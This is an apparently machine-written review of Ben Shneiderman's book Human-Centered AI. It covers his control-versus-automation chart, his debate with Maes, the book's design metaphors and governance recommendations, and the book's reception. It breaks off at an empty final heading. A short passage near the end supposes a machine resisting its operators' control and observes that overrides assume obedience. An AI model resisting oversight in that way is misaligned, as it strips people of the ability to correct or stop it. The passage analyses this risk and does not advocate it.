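# Ben Shneiderman's book Human-Centered AI (2022): its argument, its reception and how it has held up

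## Before the book: the case against trading control for automation

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published *Human-Centered AI* with Oxford University Press in February 2022. The book is about designing products that use artificial intelligence (AI), and its central claim is that designers can automate more of a task without taking control away from the user. Shneiderman uses the term human-centered AI (HCAI) for AI that extends people's abilities and keeps them in charge. He also argues that computers should be tools, not imitation people, and that AI needs the kind of oversight that aviation and medicine already have.

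Shneiderman (2022) writes on the project page *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the book greatly expands on a few earlier papers. Two concern the goals of AI research and its governance. Another, about control and automation, came out in February 2020 and takes up a dispute Shneiderman had been having since the 1990s.

### The dispute with Pattie Maes

Shneiderman works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. He headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and in 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at objects on a screen, act on them in small reversible steps and see the result immediately. Dragging a file into a trash can is a familiar example.

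In 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory about software agents at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes used "agent" to mean a program that learns a user's habits, takes the initiative and keeps working while the user does something else. Her group had built one that would sell a second-hand CD for its owner, who might tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and bargain hard for two months. Maes argued that the World Wide Web was too large and changeable for anyone to manage by hand, that most new users had no training, and that overloaded people delegate. She said she would not want to repair her own car, however good the controls for doing it were.

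Shneiderman answered that people can take responsibility for the results of their software when they can see and predict what it does. He thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents let programmers and operators avoid responsibility. In a press release, the conference organisers, CHI 97 (1997), summarised his view that agents work autonomously, while most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

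Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": adaptive algorithms could run below the surface, as they do under the hood of a car, if what the user sees stays predictable. Asked how much autonomous behaviour he would accept, he said he favoured more automation if it preserved people's sense of control and their responsibility. His 2020 argument more or less develops that reply into a chart. He has since become more critical of machine autonomy. In the essay *Human-Centered AI*, for Issues in Science and Technology, he grants that both views have value but calls design that starts from machine autonomy dangerous.

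### Ten levels on one line

The idea that Shneiderman set out to replace comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and their work gave later engineers a list of ten levels of automation:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
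| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to judge that necessary |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

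Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls this list "mind-limiting". As automation increases, the person loses the choice of options, then the veto, and finally any right to know what happened. A designer who thinks in these terms cannot choose both high automation and high human control. The Society of Automotive Engineers adopted six levels of driving automation based on the same assumption. Shneiderman admits that many textbooks repeated it, "including my own".

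Others had raised concerns about the levels of automation before Shneiderman. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than he expected, and a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board judged them unproductive as a basis for planning research. Sheridan and two co-authors had by then refined the scheme to rate separately how far a machine gathers information, analyses it, decides and acts. Shneiderman argues that the refined scheme still implied that full automation was the goal.

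That reading seems too strong. Researchers in this tradition also used the scale to argue for stopping partway. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, discusses intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what is going on. The list has a different weakness, which supports Shneiderman's case. Computers at levels 5 and 10 may run the same calculation and differ only in whether someone has to approve the result. So the "levels of automation" are in large part levels of human authority over a single decision, and a poor measure of how much work the machine does.

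### Two axes in place of one

Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework plots human control on the vertical axis and computer automation on the horizontal axis, both from low to high. Each corner has its own typical devices.

An airbag belongs at the lower right, with high automation and low control, because it has to inflate before anyone could react. Pacemakers and anti-lock brakes are there too. Since nobody can step in, Shneiderman wants their makers to design them with extreme care, test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use. Playing the piano belongs at the upper left because, although a machine could produce the notes, the player wants to master the instrument. At the lower left are simple devices such as mousetraps and clocks, as well as land mines.

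Designers should "often, but not always" aim for the upper right, where control and automation are both high. This combination suits complicated tasks that engineers understand poorly and that vary each time. As a setting becomes standard, the way elevator shafts have, the computer can take over more of the task. Shneiderman wants systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy. He says reliability comes from sound engineering practice, safety from the way managers run an organisation, and trustworthiness from independent oversight.

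His method for reaching the upper right, the "Prometheus Principles", is largely direct manipulation renamed. The user should always see the objects that matter, act in quick and reversible steps, and get feedback on each action, on progress and on completion. With an elevator, for example, the button lights up when a passenger presses it, and a display shows the car approaching. Algorithms select which car to send, backup systems guard against a fall, and firefighters have a key to override the system.

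Shneiderman's best example is the phone camera. It sets focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the photographer previews the picture and can change most of the settings. During the 1997 debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the event, and nearly every picture came out blurred because he did not know that it focused on the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took this as a lesson that agents do not always do what people expect. In 2020 he grants that autofocus may pick out a bush in front of the person, but adds that a knowledgeable user can touch the right spot on the screen. Users' knowledge also matters a good deal in the accidents he cites.

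### Too much automation, and too much control

The outer edges of the chart are danger zones. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In his account, the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained pilots to override it.

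The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, supports his point about the importance of knowledge. MCAS acted on the reading of one of two sensors on the fuselage. The day before the first crash, a bad reading triggered it on the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the others to use two cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not record that they had used the switches. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the aircraft crashed, although the new crew had the same switches within reach.

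The committee was harsher on Boeing than Shneiderman is. *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (Insurance Journal, 2020) quotes it accusing the company of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots. The committee also blamed weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before the aircraft could fly again, the FAA required, among other safeguards, that MCAS take data from two sensors. That repair keeps the automation and improves it, so "excessive" is an odd word for the fault. The aircraft lacked sound engineering and a crew who understood the system.

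His other case is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing its path. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the truck driver had failed to yield, that the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, and that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage for long periods. Shneiderman quotes the board's report as warning against automation introduced "because we can". Those words come from a concurring statement by one member, Christopher Hart, which the chairman joined, not from the board's findings.

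The remedy is more awkward for the framework than the misattribution, because it limits automation by taking a choice away from the human. Hart wanted the car to allow Autopilot only in the conditions its makers had designed it for, "rather than leaving that decision up to the driver", and the NTSB recommended the same to manufacturers. The driver had also formally kept full control throughout, since he had a steering wheel and a brake, and the board found that he had enough sight distance to act.

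Shneiderman's answer to excessive human control is the interlock, a device that blocks an action until it is safe. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. A jet's reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F. Software can do the same by rejecting values outside a permitted range. He thinks deadly "human mistakes" are failures of design. He concedes that a bad interlock, such as a car that keeps locking its own doors, is merely annoying.

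### The pain pump

Shneiderman illustrates all four corners with one product, the pump that gives pain relief to patients after surgery or in severe illness. The simplest version, at the lower left, is a morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount. At the lower right, a more automated machine varies the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The patient still cannot control the dose, and the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.

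At the upper left, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. Because an overdose could kill, an interlock blocks another dose for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. At the upper right, the patient still has the trigger, but the pump uses sensors and machine learning to set a dose that suits the patient and the disease. The patient can get an explanation of why the pump limits the medicine. Staff in a hospital control center supervise hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review audit trails of what each pump did.

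The drip and the sensor-driven machine show, in a limited way, that automation and control are separate quantities, because automation rises from one to the other while the patient has no control over either. The comparison that matters for Shneiderman's thesis is between the two pumps with triggers. With the smarter pump, the patient still decides when to ask, but software takes over more of the decision about how much to give. Sheridan and Verplank's list can describe this without a second axis, by putting the request at level 1 and the dose at around level 7. On this view, the smart pump divides the job between patient and machine, and within each part more automation still means less human control.

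A defender could fairly reply that patients want relief, not milligrams, so a pump that doses well gives them more control over their pain. But this changes the meaning of the vertical axis from the decisions a person makes to the results they get. The control center raises a further difficulty because the control it adds belongs to the hospital staff, and the chart's single axis for "human" control doesn't distinguish between the at least two groups of people in this example.

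The camera is a better example than the pump because a photographer can overrule the automatic focus, so the automation helps while taking away little control. A patient cannot override the pump's dose limit, because the limit exists to prevent that.

### No ruler for either axis

Disputes like this are hard to settle because the paper has no measure of control or automation. Shneiderman acknowledges this and lists objective, task-specific measures as an important direction for research.

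Shneiderman's readers have placed systems on his chart of automation and human control themselves. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, classifies a word processor with a spell-checker as low in both, although Shneiderman had cited spell checking as a feature whose designers take care to preserve the user's control. Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, had to write definitions before they could sort the systems in 108 education studies. They tied control to people's sense of agency and their freedom to configure a system, and automation to the complexity of the software and the number of stages it handles. By these definitions, 47% of the systems were high on both, 32% had high control and low automation, 12% were low on both and 10% had low control and high automation. This is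 decent evidence that people can use the chart to sort real products, but weak evidence about educational software in general, because the review included only studies that had involved teachers, students or other stakeholders. A different definition of control would also move some systems to another category.

The lack of a measure also makes it less clear what the claim is. Shneiderman needs only a counterexample to the rule that more automation always means less control, and the camera is a good one. His readers often credit him with the stronger claim that the two axes are independent, as *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* and *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a paper on teacher education, both do. But two things can be high together without being independent. Height and weight, for example, are separate measurements that tend to rise together. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence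 (HCAI)* (2026) keeps closer to the original when it credits him with decoupling automation and control and says that designers should "often" pursue both.

Some experimental evidence links greater automation to a weaker feeling of control. People tend to underestimate the time between their own action and its effect, and psychologists use this "intentional binding" as an indirect measure of how much someone feels they caused the effect. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues applied it to a simulated flight task in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). The task was to choose a new heading to avoid a conflict with other traffic, enter it and press a button to engage it. The experimenters automated these steps to four different degrees, and participants estimated how long the confirmation took to appear. According to the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the estimates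 grew longer with each increase in automation, which means the binding weakened.

This is evidence against independence, but weaker than it might seem. The automation took over steps that the participants would otherwise have performed, so the one-dimensional scale was built into the experiment. The experiment did not test a design like the phone camera's, with more automation and more ways to intervene. A later study, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found that the sense of control depends on more than the amount of automation. Feeling in control is also different from being in control, as the Williston crash suggests.

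Near the end of the paper, Shneiderman raises two worries that he leaves as open questions. Automation can erode the skills people need when it fails, and people find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have anything to do. Both problems can reduce people's control over time, even in a product with every button and display he recommends. The second applies to his own pain pump example, because the control center staff would be watching for rare faults among hundreds of machines.

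## The 2022 book: its five parts, design metaphors and governance plan

The chart of control and automation became Part 2 of the book. A June 2020 paper on the goals of AI research grew into Part 3, on design metaphors, and an October 2020 paper on governance grew into Part 4. Shneiderman matched the papers to these parts in lecture slides from October 2021. Part 4, which deals with managers, auditors and regulators, runs to more than 80 pages, about twice the length of Part 2.

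Part 1, on foundations, and Part 5, on future work, are mostly additions. Each part also closes with a "Skeptic's Corner", where Shneiderman raises objections to what he has just argued. Some of his answers are thin. Andrada notes in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the skeptics in Part 4 complain that AI "threatens the environment, fosters unhealthy working conditions, and mistreats users". Shneiderman replies that "more positive outcomes are possible", which doesn't address the harm AI is accused of doing now.

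### Rationalists, empiricists and jobs

Part 1 opens by contrasting what Shneiderman calls rationalists, who favour logical thinking based on laboratory research, with empiricists, who observe the real world with empathy for human needs. He was already using this contrast in a talk at Stanford in October 2019. In *Summary and Skeptic's Corner* (2022), the chapter that ends Part 1, he says he has come to blend the two.

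Shneiderman criticizes rationalism because developers build a model in the laboratory and then release it into a world more complicated than the one they planned for. Killoran and Park (2024) write in *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman* that he thinks this may explain why catastrophes happen. He wants designers to start from theory and then test their systems in real settings, looking for biases and rare cases. Testing can't remove all the risk, so someone must also be able to step in.

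The advice is sensible, but the labels don't fit it well. Philosophers use them for a dispute over whether knowledge comes from reason or from experience, and a laboratory experiment is a kind of experience. Machine learning is also hardly a rationalist method, because it extracts patterns from data. Shneiderman is contrasting testing in the laboratory with testing in use. In September 2022 he chose plainer names in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Both Pragmatists and Blue-Sky Visionaries* (Shneiderman, 2022), where he asked the lofty thinkers to accept help from "muddy-boots pragmatists".

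Part 1 also has a chapter on whether automation will cause widespread unemployment. In the book's introduction, Shneiderman promises that a human-centered approach will calm fears of this. By the end of Part 1, he describes the disruption to people's working lives as real and calls for substantial efforts to improve workers' welfare and reduce inequality. These positions are compatible if total employment stays steady while particular workers lose their jobs. A well-designed tool that lets one person do the work of three gives that person more power, but the other two may still lose their jobs.

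### Two goals and their changing names

Shneiderman's June 2020 paper distinguished two goals of AI research, emulation and application. He calls them "AI science" and "AI engineering" on his project page, and the science goal and the innovation goal in the book. *Science and Innovation Goals* (2022), the book's chapter 12, defines the science goal as studying how people perceive, think and move in order to build computers that match or outdo them at tasks, and the innovation goal as using HCAI methods to develop widely used products and services.

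He considers both goals valuable but thinks designers go wrong when they apply lessons from the first to the second, for example by assuming that a product should resemble a person. He calls this the "obstacle of animism", a phrase from the historian of technology Lewis Mumford. Mumford argued that successful machines depart from living models; aircraft, for example, do not flap their wings.

The new names changed the substance of the argument. "Emulation" suggests imitation, but a computer can perform a task as well as a person without resembling one. Killoran and Park report that Shneiderman gives identifying breast cancer tumours as a task suited to the science goal. A program for this task need only match a radiologist's results, so Mumford's warning doesn't apply to it. The innovation goal has a different problem because its definition includes HCAI methods. The success of products built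 under that goal cannot show that those methods caused it, unless someone compares those products with ones built another way.

### Supertools and tele-bots

Part 3 contrasts four metaphors that Shneiderman distrusts with four that he prefers. The first pair, the intelligent agent and the supertool, continues his dispute with Maes. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) describes an agent as software that thinks like a human, and a supertool as powerful automation that complements and enhances what the user can do. Shneiderman's examples of supertools include spelling correction, route selection in navigation apps and the phone camera.

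The most elaborate is the Bloomberg Terminal, a system for financial data with its own keyboard and one or more large screens. Its windows don't overlap, and users keep them in fixed places so they know where to look. Clicking in one window brings up related information in others. More than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year for it. This is good evidence that experts will pay for dense displays they can control, but these users are trained professionals, and Maes had been talking about people with no training.

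Shneiderman offered Maes the same compromise in 1997 that he makes here, which is that AI can work below the surface if users keep controls they can understand. The camera fits this well, but the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, fits less well because it chooses its own route around the furniture and its owner can't preview that route as a photographer previews a picture. In his 2021 slides, Shneiderman avoids the difficulty by listing the Roomba as an active appliance, along with rice cookers and dishwashers.

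His case against robot teammates is the most fully argued of the four. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from chapter 14, Shneiderman starts with studies by Clifford Nass and his team at Stanford, which showed that people respond socially to computers designed to be like humans. Shneiderman calls it "Nass's fallacy" to conclude from this that designers should make robots social. Nass had not considered whether another design would work better. Nass later wrote with his student Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates", because the label raises expectations that the machine cannot meet. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan adds that people may become attached to a human-like robot and misuse it, or expect it to take responsibility.

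Responsibility is central for Shneiderman. He says no legal system holds a computer liable, and he doesn't expect this to change. Neil Armstrong used plenty of automation to land the Lunar Module, but he was in charge and the module was not his partner. The Mercury astronauts rejected an early capsule design that had no window they could see through to steer their own re-entry. The US Air Force began to call its drones "remotely piloted vehicles" to make clear who is responsible for them.

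He also thinks the teammate metaphor wastes what computers do best. One team building a rescue robot had it text operators descriptions of what its camera saw, though a photo or video would have given them more information sooner. That was a bad design, but it is only one project. Shneiderman says flatly that there are better designs than human-like ones for rescue, bomb disposal and pipe inspection, where operators typically steer wheeled or tracked vehicles from a distance. He supports this mostly with examples of successful products rather than tests comparing designs.

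Shneiderman's main example of a tele-bot, a machine that a person operates from a distance, is the da Vinci surgical robot. A surgeon at a console guides its instruments into small, hard-to-reach body cavities. Its maker, Intuitive Surgical, insists that "Robots don't perform surgery." The company has an interest in saying so, because the statement places responsibility for the operation on the surgeon. As Shneiderman describes it, the da Vinci is better evidence for remote control than for combining human control with high automation. Drones illustrate the combination better, because they can hover, follow waypoints or return to their take-off point by themselves while a pilot remains in charge.

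As a compromise, Shneiderman proposes in this chapter to build "mature and proven features" of teammate designs into devices that people control. He doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, but he objects to designers taking the word literally.

### Control centers and active appliances

The third pair concerns machines that run without human intervention. Engineers who pursue "assured autonomy" try to guarantee that these machines will behave safely on their own. In chapter 15, *Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022), Shneiderman instead proposes supervised autonomy, in which algorithms do most of the work and operators watch through control panels or from a control center. He presents this as a combined strategy already in use in air traffic control, utilities and the military. He says it works when operators have a clear idea of what the machine will do next.

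His showpiece is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where dozens of operators look after the Mars rovers. The rovers use sensors to detect obstacles and cliffs, and plan their own way around them. He calls this an excellent combination of high control and high automation, but the operators' control consists of setting goals and reviewing results. A radio signal takes about nine minutes to travel 100 million miles, and Mars is often farther away than that, so nobody in California can stop a rover at the edge of a cliff. The rover has to handle emergencies alone. It also has dozens of people watching over it, whereas the staff in the pain pump example supervise hundreds of pumps. The rovers therefore show that supervision works when an agency can afford many supervisors, but they are little evidence that it works for cheaper systems.

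Killoran and Park report that Shneiderman recommends "safety-first" car designs that use AI for parking, lane following and collision avoidance, instead of driverless vehicles. More generally, he called finding principles that combine control and automation "the current grand challenge" in an interview for The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*.

The last pair, the social robot and the active appliance, gets the longest chapter in Part 3. Shneiderman's example of a social robot is Asimo, Honda's humanoid. He argues that many researchers assume people will accept a robot as a social partner if it has the right appearance, size and manner. Asimo was popular at trade shows, but Taylor (2022) reports in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* that such robots often struggle with basic practical tasks. Shneiderman would rather researchers learn from simple devices that millions of people already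 use. An active appliance, such as a thermostat, senses and acts without looking or talking like a person.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human form. A thermostat has one easy job, while Asimo had to walk on two legs, and it might have disappointed buyers because of immature engineering rather than its shape. Shneiderman grants that social robots can entertain and might keep older people company, and he says human-like machines succeed as crash test dummies and medical mannequins, where the purpose is to copy a body.

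The preferred metaphors also don't always produce designs in the corner of the chart he recommends. In his slides the pacemaker is an active appliance, but in the 2020 paper it is a standard example of high automation with low human control. None of the four preferred designs imitates a person, but they don't all give the user much control.

### Fifteen recommendations

Part 4 is about how people govern AI systems. The October 2020 paper has 15 recommendations: five for software teams, aimed at reliability; five for organisations, aimed at safety; and five for industries, aimed at trustworthiness.

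| Teams | Organisations | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trails and tools to analyse them | Leaders' commitment to safety | Government intervention and regulation |
| Software engineering workflows | Hiring and training for safety | External audits by accounting firms |
| Verification and validation testing | Reporting of failures and near misses | Insurance against AI failures |
| Bias testing | Internal review boards | Pressure and ideas from civil society groups |
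| Explainable user interfaces | Alignment with industry standards | Standards and research from professional bodies |

Most of these follow a model from an older industry. Audit trails are based on the flight data recorder, which investigators use to reconstruct air crashes. Shneiderman wants one for "every robot", and for self-driving cars and stock-trading algorithms. Research Features, a magazine that explains academic work, adds that the record should include who designed, coded, tested and revised the system. Analysts can then study how people avoided an accident as well as how they caused one.

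Near-miss reporting also comes from aviation, where NASA runs a public system for it. The Food and Drug Administration similarly collects reports of harm from medicines. Hospitals are the model for review boards, which meet monthly to discuss what went wrong. Shneiderman illustrates explainable interfaces with a mortgage application. He would let applicants explore the decision beforehand, for instance by moving sliders to see which changes would alter the result, whereas the usual approach is to explain a rejection afterwards.

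Shneiderman models external audits on the work of accounting firms, which check a company's financial statements and could review its AI projects too. Auditors often work closely with a client's audit committee, which he considers an advantage because the client is then more likely to act on their advice. The same closeness can make an auditor reluctant to deliver bad news. He models insurance on the building industry, where insurers have long required compliance with codes for structural strength and fire safety. An insurer can similarly refuse to cover a dangerous AI system, but to set a price it needs to know how often such systems fail. Insurance would therefore work best after near-miss reporting and audit trails had produced several years of records.

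Shneiderman has modest expectations for the plan. Research Features reports that no industry is likely to adopt all 15 recommendations, that each still needs research to validate it, and that wide adoption "will take decades". A company can test each component of a self-driving car or a health records system, but the whole system is harder to check, and its many suppliers may change their parts from day to day. Skeptics also expect short-term schedules and competition to weaken any commitment to safety. In response, he proposes annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, but this leaves open who would make companies publish them.

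The book gives government regulation more weight than the paper did, moving it from one of the five industry recommendations to its own chapter. Killoran and Park therefore count four levels of governance instead of three. Shneiderman argues that careful regulation can speed up innovation, as he believes it did with car safety and fuel efficiency.

### A safety board for algorithms

Shneiderman called for independent oversight before he wrote about HCAI. In a November 2016 opinion article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), he argued that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms require such oversight. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), the slides for a talk in London, divides the work into planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis.

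The planning oversight would happen before anyone used the algorithm. In the Science Friday radio interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman compared it to a zoning board that reviews the plans for a house and an inspector who later certifies that people can live there. His model for monitoring is the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, and his model for investigating disasters and publishing the results is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). He also objected to "hold harmless" contracts, in which software developers disclaim liability for failures.

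The proposal included a National Algorithm Safety Board. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, the board would review how important programs work, investigate their failures and inform the public. Deciding its powers is the difficult part, and the 2017 slides list subpoenas and the enforcement of recommendations among the issues. The NTSB has no enforcement power, so it could only make recommendations after the Williston crash. A board on that model would depend on regulators or insurers to act on its reports, which may be why the book combines independent oversight with so many other institutions.

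### Measuring trust and learning from older people

In Part 5, Shneiderman sets an agenda for research, including citizen science, work against misinformation and the search for new treatments and vaccines. One chapter offers a scale for assessing how trustworthy a system is, although he acknowledges that universal measures of human-centered outcomes are hard to establish. Killoran and Park quote one item from the scale, "fairness was tested". A system that failed its fairness test would still satisfy this item, because the item covers only whether the test was done. This suits Shneiderman's view that trustworthiness comes from oversight, but a buyer would also want to know the result.

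The next chapter, "Caring for and Learning from Older Adults", applies the approach to one group of users. In a later conference talk, *Technology Design to Support Caring for and Learning from Older Adults*, Shneiderman (2026) says care is "only half of the story", because younger people can also learn from older people's experience and skills. He sorts older adults' needs into 18 classes, from mobility and cooking to finances. Only two, mentoring and contributing, are plainly about what older people give to others, so the list is still mostly about care.

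### Human-level AI and loss of control

In his 2021 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman denies that machines acting by themselves could meaningfully surpass or replace people in intelligence, creativity or responsibility. He is a little more cautious in chapter 14 of the book, where he writes that computers do not "readily" match passion, empathy, humility and intuition, and that people are the creative force in science and art.

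This is compatible with the science goal, which allows computers to do particular tasks better than people. It also makes his position hard to test. Better performance at any number of tasks would not refute it, because he could say the tasks leave out something meaningful. Responsibility differs in kind from intelligence and creativity because the law assigns it, and a very capable machine might have none.

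The book offers more reassurance than analysis about threats to humanity's survival or future. The University of Maryland's *New book by Ben Shneiderman focuses on Human-Centered AI opportunities* announced it as a book about AI's opportunities, not its risks. In the introduction, Shneiderman observes that popular dreams and nightmares about AI both end with machines in charge. He offers a third possibility in which people keep control, and says HCAI will "reduce the prospects for out-of-control technologies". His first 2020 paper had also suggested that human-centered design could reduce existential threats.

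The 2021 slides that summarise the book list three threats: malicious actors, bias and flawed software. A machine that resisted its operators' control would fit only under flawed software, and would be an unusual case of it. Most of Shneiderman's remedies, from the control panel to the override, assume that the machine will obey when someone uses them.

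## How researchers, philosophers and policy readers received the book

Most reviewers came from human-computer interaction and neighbouring fields, and most of them liked the book. In 2023 it won the computing and information sciences category of the PROSE awards, which the Association of American Publishers gives to scholarly and professional works, according to the University of Maryland's *Book Authored by Ben Shneiderman Wins Literary PROSE Award*. AI safety researchers, who study machines that might resist their operators, seem to have paid the book little attention, and machine learning researchers apparently wrote little about it either.

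Oxford University Press prints praise for the book from the AI researchers Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, and from the HCI researcher Yvonne Rogers, who calls it "truly trailblazing". Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, so they are weak evidence of what a field thinks. Mackworth's is the most informative because he expected the book to be controversial and urged AI scientists to engage with it even if they disagreed.

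### A familiar message, repeated

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines such as aircraft, had been making many of Shneiderman's points for 40 years. The reviewer for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) welcomed him as a "kindred spirit" among computer scientists, but complained that the book is too long, that it cites too little recent human factors research, and that some later chapters cover subjects, such as accident investigation, that have little to do with AI in particular.

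The reviewer partly excused the missing research because Shneiderman was writing for computer scientists. The omission is still a weakness, because his 2020 paper left open how to stop people losing skills and vigilance as automation increases, a problem that human factors researchers study.

The science writer Brian Clegg was blunter about the length in a January 2022 review. Each part of the book opens with an outline and closes with a summary, and the phone camera example recurs many times in almost the same words. Clegg was frustrated that an expert on interfaces had given his own book such a bad interface. He thought the useful content would fit into a couple of magazine articles, but he also called the book one of the most important on AI in the last few years. Shneiderman concedes on his project page that Clegg's review "makes some sharp points". Andrada notes in Shneiderman's defence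 that the introductions allow people to read each part independently. That helps a manager who only wants the governance plan.

### When nobody has time to step in

Ronald Baecker, another HCI researcher, agrees with Shneiderman that robots should not look like people. In *Human-Centered AI — an important new book by Ben Shneiderman*, he worries about uses of AI where mistakes are serious. If Siri mishears a request, the user can repeat it more slowly. But Baecker fears that in self-driving cars, senior care and autonomous weapons, people will not have time to take control, or that whoever deploys the system will decide they don't have time.

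Shneiderman's best reply is his discussion of the airbag, where careful design and testing replace human control. But an airbag only has to deploy or not, based on a few measurements, and engineers can run enough crash tests to check that it works. A self-driving car encounters situations that nobody listed in advance, which is where Shneiderman most wants a person in control.

For cars, Shneiderman has another answer, a "safety-first" design that keeps a driver. This is reasonable advice for a designer but less help to a regulator dealing with a company that has already built a driverless car. Senior care is a different problem. A carer often has minutes rather than milliseconds to respond, so the shortage is more likely to be of carers than of time.

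### Tool or teammate

Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, made the main objection from robotics, disputing Shneiderman's view that computers are only tools and never potential teammates. She argues that some work needs a machine with a body and gives the example of the da Vinci surgical robot, which works through smaller incisions than traditional techniques allow.

Taylor's example of the da Vinci surgical robot supports Shneiderman. A surgeon operates it, and Shneiderman presents it as a tele-bot, a type of machine that Taylor lists among his supertools. Earlier in her review, she classes it as a system with high human control and low automation. Her example shows that some tasks need a machine with a body, but not that the machine should be a teammate. A hospital robot that had to act while the nurse was busy with someone else would have been a harder case for Shneiderman.

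Researchers on human-AI teams have a better argument, that Shneiderman misunderstands the word "teammate". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and work towards a particular goal. In the committee's opinion, "teammate does not imply humanness", since people and animals make good teams. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports the same complaint from critics of the tool view, who think its supporters fail to distinguish machines that cooperate with people from machines that are as capable as people. A search dog, for example, cooperates with its handler without resembling a person. Shneiderman's warnings about imitating people apply only to machines that are as capable as people.

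Shneiderman could answer that people understand "teammate" in its ordinary sense. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, whom he cites, required teammates to share goals and mental models, put the group's needs before their own and trust each other. Other researchers in McCarthy's review require only that a machine make decisions within its domain, respond to new problems and coordinate with people. Machines can meet this definition more easily, but users who don't know it may still expect the other qualities Groom and Nass listed.

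McCarthy draws the opposite conclusion from users' expectations. He thinks that because people readily attribute minds to machines, designers should assume users will see AI as a teammate and plan for that. But Shneiderman objects only to encouraging users to see AI this way, not to planning for it.

The critics also find his examples too simple, because cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots do not involve the complex, parallel thinking that teaming researchers have in mind. This criticism is fair for the camera but less fair for the Mars rovers, which he also uses as an example.

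The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* supports Shneiderman. It presents the supertool as a rebuttal of J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined the computer as a colleague, and as a development of Douglas Engelbart's 1962 idea of augmenting human abilities. It associates treating computers as teammates with unclear responsibility and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. But the Williston crash suggests that people can also trust a tool too much.

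The two sides agree more about authority than their slogans suggest. In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, Xu and Gao (2023) want AI to become a teammate, but they insist that humans lead the team and keep ultimate authority. In a car, for example, they want the driver and the software to share the driving, with the driver in charge. They call teaming an opportunity to put human-centered AI into practice.

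Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems should be allowed to start actions on their own. In a 2022 exchange with the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defends the teammate view, Shneiderman's formula for using a supertool was "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution", which leaves the person to start every action. By contrast, Wei Xu's 2026 handbook chapter, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists the ability to initiate actions as something AI systems now share with people. A machine with that ability could catch a problem its user had missed, but it could also do something the user didn't want. Researchers could test which happens more often in a given job without settling whether to call the machine a tool or a teammate.

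McCarthy favours judging the performance of people and machines together, although he also finds the teammate metaphor compelling. Citing Shneiderman, he reports that the tool view is in the minority. The argument continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making.

### Which humans, and whose control

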